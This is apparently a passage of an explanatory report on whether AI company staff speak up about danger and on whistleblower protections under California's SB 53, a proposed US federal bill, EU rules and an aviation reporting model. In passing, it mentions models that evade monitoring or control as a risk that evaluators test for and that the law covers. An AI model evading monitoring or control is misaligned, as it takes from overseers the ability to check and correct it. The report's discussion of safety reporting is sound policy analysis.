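| 5% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 8% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.6% |

Silence is almost useless as evidence in the top row and fairly reassuring in the bottom one. It is also stronger evidence when more people would know about a problem. If 100 employees knew and each had a 2% chance of speaking up, silence would lower the chance that the problem exists to about 3%. Staff silence is therefore less informative at a company that shares sensitive information with only a few people.

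OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement made estimates based on people's silence especially unreliable, because those who had signed could not reveal that they had agreed to stay silent. If each person had a 2% chance of speaking out but an outsider assumed 20%, the outsider would have put the chance of a problem at 2.6% instead of 17%.

Dismissals can have a similar effect even when the company has good reasons for them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. If the dismissals cut each person's chance of speaking up from 20% to 10%, the chance that a problem exists when nobody speaks up would rise from 2.6% to 8%.

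Employees at one company also react to the same events, so their decisions to speak up are not independent. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that staff are frightened and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, or that they are confident and each has a 38% chance. The average chance is still 20%, but silence now lowers the chance of a problem only to 9%, because everyone may be frightened.

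### Who speaks

The employees who speak out are not a random sample of the staff, since many are secure enough to take the risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great influence over their employers. Employees who need the salary or a work visa are less free to object, and may see different problems than star researchers do.

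Other employees raise concerns as they leave. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior figures publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in his resignation letter that the world was in peril. People who lose trust in a company are more likely to leave, so former employees are probably more worried than current ones.

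Employees who raise concerns outside the company may also end up speaking for people who left quietly. After several safety researchers quit OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not explain every resignation but suspected that the others shared his view. He thought OpenAI was close to building AI with general human abilities and was not ready for it. He may have been right, but readers heard his explanation for other people's decisions.

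Joining a large group makes speaking safer. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang, who signed it, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the petition, so this share doesn't show how many were worried.

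Anonymity also lowers the risk, but readers can't tell who is speaking. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

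Like Dzieza's interviews with contractors, these accounts show that the disagreement exists but not how common each view is. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

A single warning can be stronger evidence of a problem at a company where employees are afraid to speak. Suppose the chance of a serious problem is 20%, each of ten employees is four times as likely to speak if there is one, and exactly one of them speaks. If employees are afraid, and the probability that each speaks is 2% with a problem and 0.5% without one, the warning raises the chance of a problem to 47%. At an open company, where those probabilities are 20% and 5%, the chance falls slightly, to 18%, because a real problem would typically have brought two warnings.

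An outside group could confidentially survey a random sample of staff instead of relying on volunteers. With 300 answers, it could estimate the share who are worried to within about six percentage points. The estimate would be sound only if most of the sample replied, and the most frightened employees would be the least likely to reply.

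## Laws that protect AI employees who report danger

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, so they gave little help to the signers of the 2024 open letter. Few laws specify how safe a model must be, so an engineer who fears that a new model could help someone build a weapon usually can't cite a law the company has broken, as an engineer could if the company dumped chemicals in a river.

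The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's goes further. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies, but only when they report matters such as securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A researcher at such a company might therefore be protected for reporting that it misled investors about a model's safety, but not for reporting that the model is unsafe.

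### California's SB 53

California tried to fill this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main protections are for a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but an engineer who makes training faster probably doesn't, even if that engineer learns about a model's dangers.

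The law protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves, one at a time, would not meet this definition because there would be no single incident.

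Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's other rules without showing that a catastrophe is likely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, an employee can report a large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for its catastrophic threshold but don't mention this option. The option is still limited, because the frameworks cover only catastrophic risks.

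In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so a reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside safety groups such as METR.

SB 53 does not protect employees who report to California's Office of Emergency Services, although it requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. An employee who used the public form would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of illegal acts. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal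 authority under SB 53.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Each frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

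### A safety evaluator and a data contractor

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco tests whether the company's models evade monitoring. The evaluator learns that managers plan to release a model without a test that the company's framework requires. The evaluator is a covered employee and can report the breach to the Attorney General or through the anonymous channel. If the evaluator instead shows the results to a researcher at an outside safety group and asks for advice, SB 53 does not protect the evaluator, and the company could treat the conversation as a leak.

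Suppose a data company pays a freelance chemist to write test questions for the same developer, and the chemist notices that the model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. This is much closer to the catastrophe that the law describes, but SB 53 does not protect the chemist, who is not the developer's employee. Some freelancers claim that they are legally employees. Even if a court agreed, the chemist would still have to show that the job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that the data company or the developer counted as the employer under the law.

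| | Safety evaluator | Data contractor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | protected | not protected |
| Proposed federal law | protected | protected against the company that pays them |
| EU rules, if the work is in the EU | protected if the report concerns a breach of EU law | the same |

### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

SB 53 makes part of an employee's case easier to prove in court. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

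Suppose a judge finds that an employee's report contributed to their dismissal, but thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed them anyway over a colleague's complaint. If the employee had to prove that the report was decisive, they would lose. Under SB 53 the company would probably lose, because 65% is more likely than not but hardly clear and convincing. This rule could matter a great deal in disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal.

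An employee can also ask for a temporary court order before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins the case can recover legal fees. But Luskin notes that the law does not specify back pay or damages, and does not stop companies from requiring private arbitration.

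### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, is broader. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act.

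Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, damages and twice the lost pay. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. Employers could not use contracts to take these rights away or force disputes into arbitration.

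The bill would only partly help the chemist. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work provided to that employer. The data company fits this definition, but the AI developer may not, because it pays the data company, not the chemist. If the developer asked the data company to drop the chemist, a court would have to decide whether the developer was liable.

The bill also lacks SB 53's requirements for an anonymous internal channel and regular notices to staff. An employee would therefore have stronger rights if dismissed but might not know about them when deciding whether to report.

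Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, and that it was still pending in November. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

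### The European Union's rules

The EU relies on a general law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019. The AI Act applied the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. The European AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive protects employees, former employees, freelancers, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so the chemist would qualify. A report must concern a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the purpose of that law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a developer who ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe the report is true.

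The directive lets employees report to an authority without telling the company. Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, it also protects people who go to the press, if an authority fails to act within the time limit, usually three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the danger to the public is imminent. If an employer takes action against an employee who reported a danger, it must prove that it had another reason.

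The directive has limited reach because the leading US developers do most of their research outside the EU. An evaluator in San Francisco could send information to the AI Office, but would probably have to contest a dismissal under American law.

### Attempts to override state law

California's SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026, but several federal proposals could weaken it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft had its own whistleblower section, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the section lacked the notices and anonymous channels that SB 53 and a similar Illinois law require.

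Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft and put the main safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names SB 53 as a target. The summary describes no whistleblower protections.

If Congress overrode SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, the law's employee provisions might survive because they concern employment. But California employees could no longer report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a breach of SB 53. They could report only catastrophic danger, which is a much narrower ground.

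Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden most of the main state AI safety laws, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part. The industry argues that without a single national standard, companies have to follow many different state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

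Stronger state laws now have a better chance of surviving. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Trump administration has also tried to stop state laws without Congress, by creating a task force to challenge them in court and by opposing bills directly. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House objected (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

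### How broad protection should be

The main argument for broader protection is that employees must decide whether to report a danger before a court decides whether the law protects them. Suppose an employee is 80% sure of being covered, 80% sure that the danger is serious enough and 80% sure of choosing the right recipient. If these judgements are independent, the chance of protection is about 51%. For this reason, Luskin argues, SB 53's narrow definitions may discourage people with reasonable concerns from reporting them. A simpler rule that covered everyone who worked on a model would remove the first of those doubts.

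The case for extending these laws to contractors is strong, because they see a model's failures while writing tests and a data company can end their work without explaining why. The change would put little burden on a developer that doesn't want to punish people for reporting to the authorities.

Employers have better reasons to worry about leaks of trade secrets and security weaknesses. The laws reduce this risk by protecting reports to officials but not public posts, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. But the Attorney General may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety when sharing them. It does not list the employee's identity among these considerations.

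That omission could matter even if officials remove the employee's name. If only three people ran a test, a manager could easily guess who reported the result. SB 53 also doesn't protect conversations in which an employee asks a lawyer or an independent expert for help.

Employers also worry about weak or malicious claims. If a company receives 50 reports a year and spends 40 hours checking each, it needs 2,000 hours of work, or about one full-time investigator, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. A false accusation can do more serious harm to the colleague it names, so investigators need to keep that person's identity confidential too. The EU requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. SB 53 requires reasonable cause and lets companies discipline employees for unrelated misconduct.

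### What aviation does differently

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, encourages people to report danger by protecting them from punishment for their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, and that airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

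The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first ran a reporting scheme itself. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the task to NASA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

A pilot who files a report within ten days of breaking a rule can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. This applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record the violation, but it can't use the report to punish the pilot.

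NASA has received more than two million reports and has sent thousands of safety alerts to the FAA and the industry. Most of the reports concern errors that caused no accident and might otherwise have gone unrecorded. NASA warns that the totals don't show how often such errors happen, because people choose whether to report. The totals don't show how much of the reporting is due to immunity either, since pilots also want to prevent crashes.

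AI developers could copy NASA's role as an independent recipient of reports more easily than the immunity offered to pilots who report. AI researchers have no government licence to lose, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not protect the job or shares they mostly fear losing. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous because hundreds of thousands of others fly similar aircraft, whereas a description of an unreleased model may identify both the company and the team.

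Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, while AI employees may be reporting a decision their managers made deliberately. Immunity would be more useful to an engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access and might otherwise hide it than to an employee reporting a manager's decision.

Congress is considering voluntary reporting schemes for AI. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a summary by House Science Committee Republicans, describes a bill for a national database of AI flaws, run by the US standards agency NIST. The summary lists common definitions and technical standards among the bill's features, but not immunity for people who report. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

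### Whether protection leads to more reports

There is better evidence for paying whistleblowers than for protecting them from retaliation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers such rewards.

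The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme offers both rewards and legal protection, so the growth in tips doesn't show the effect of either one alone. The programme received 3,001 tips in 2012 and 24,980 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, but the number more than tripled even without theirs.

Nobody has published figures comparing how often AI employees reported danger before and after a law took effect. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from January 2027, but small numbers will make changes hard to interpret. If employees normally sent two reports a year, four or more would arrive by chance in about one year in seven, even if the law had changed nothing. A year with no reports could mean that employees saw no danger, didn't qualify for protection or didn't trust it.
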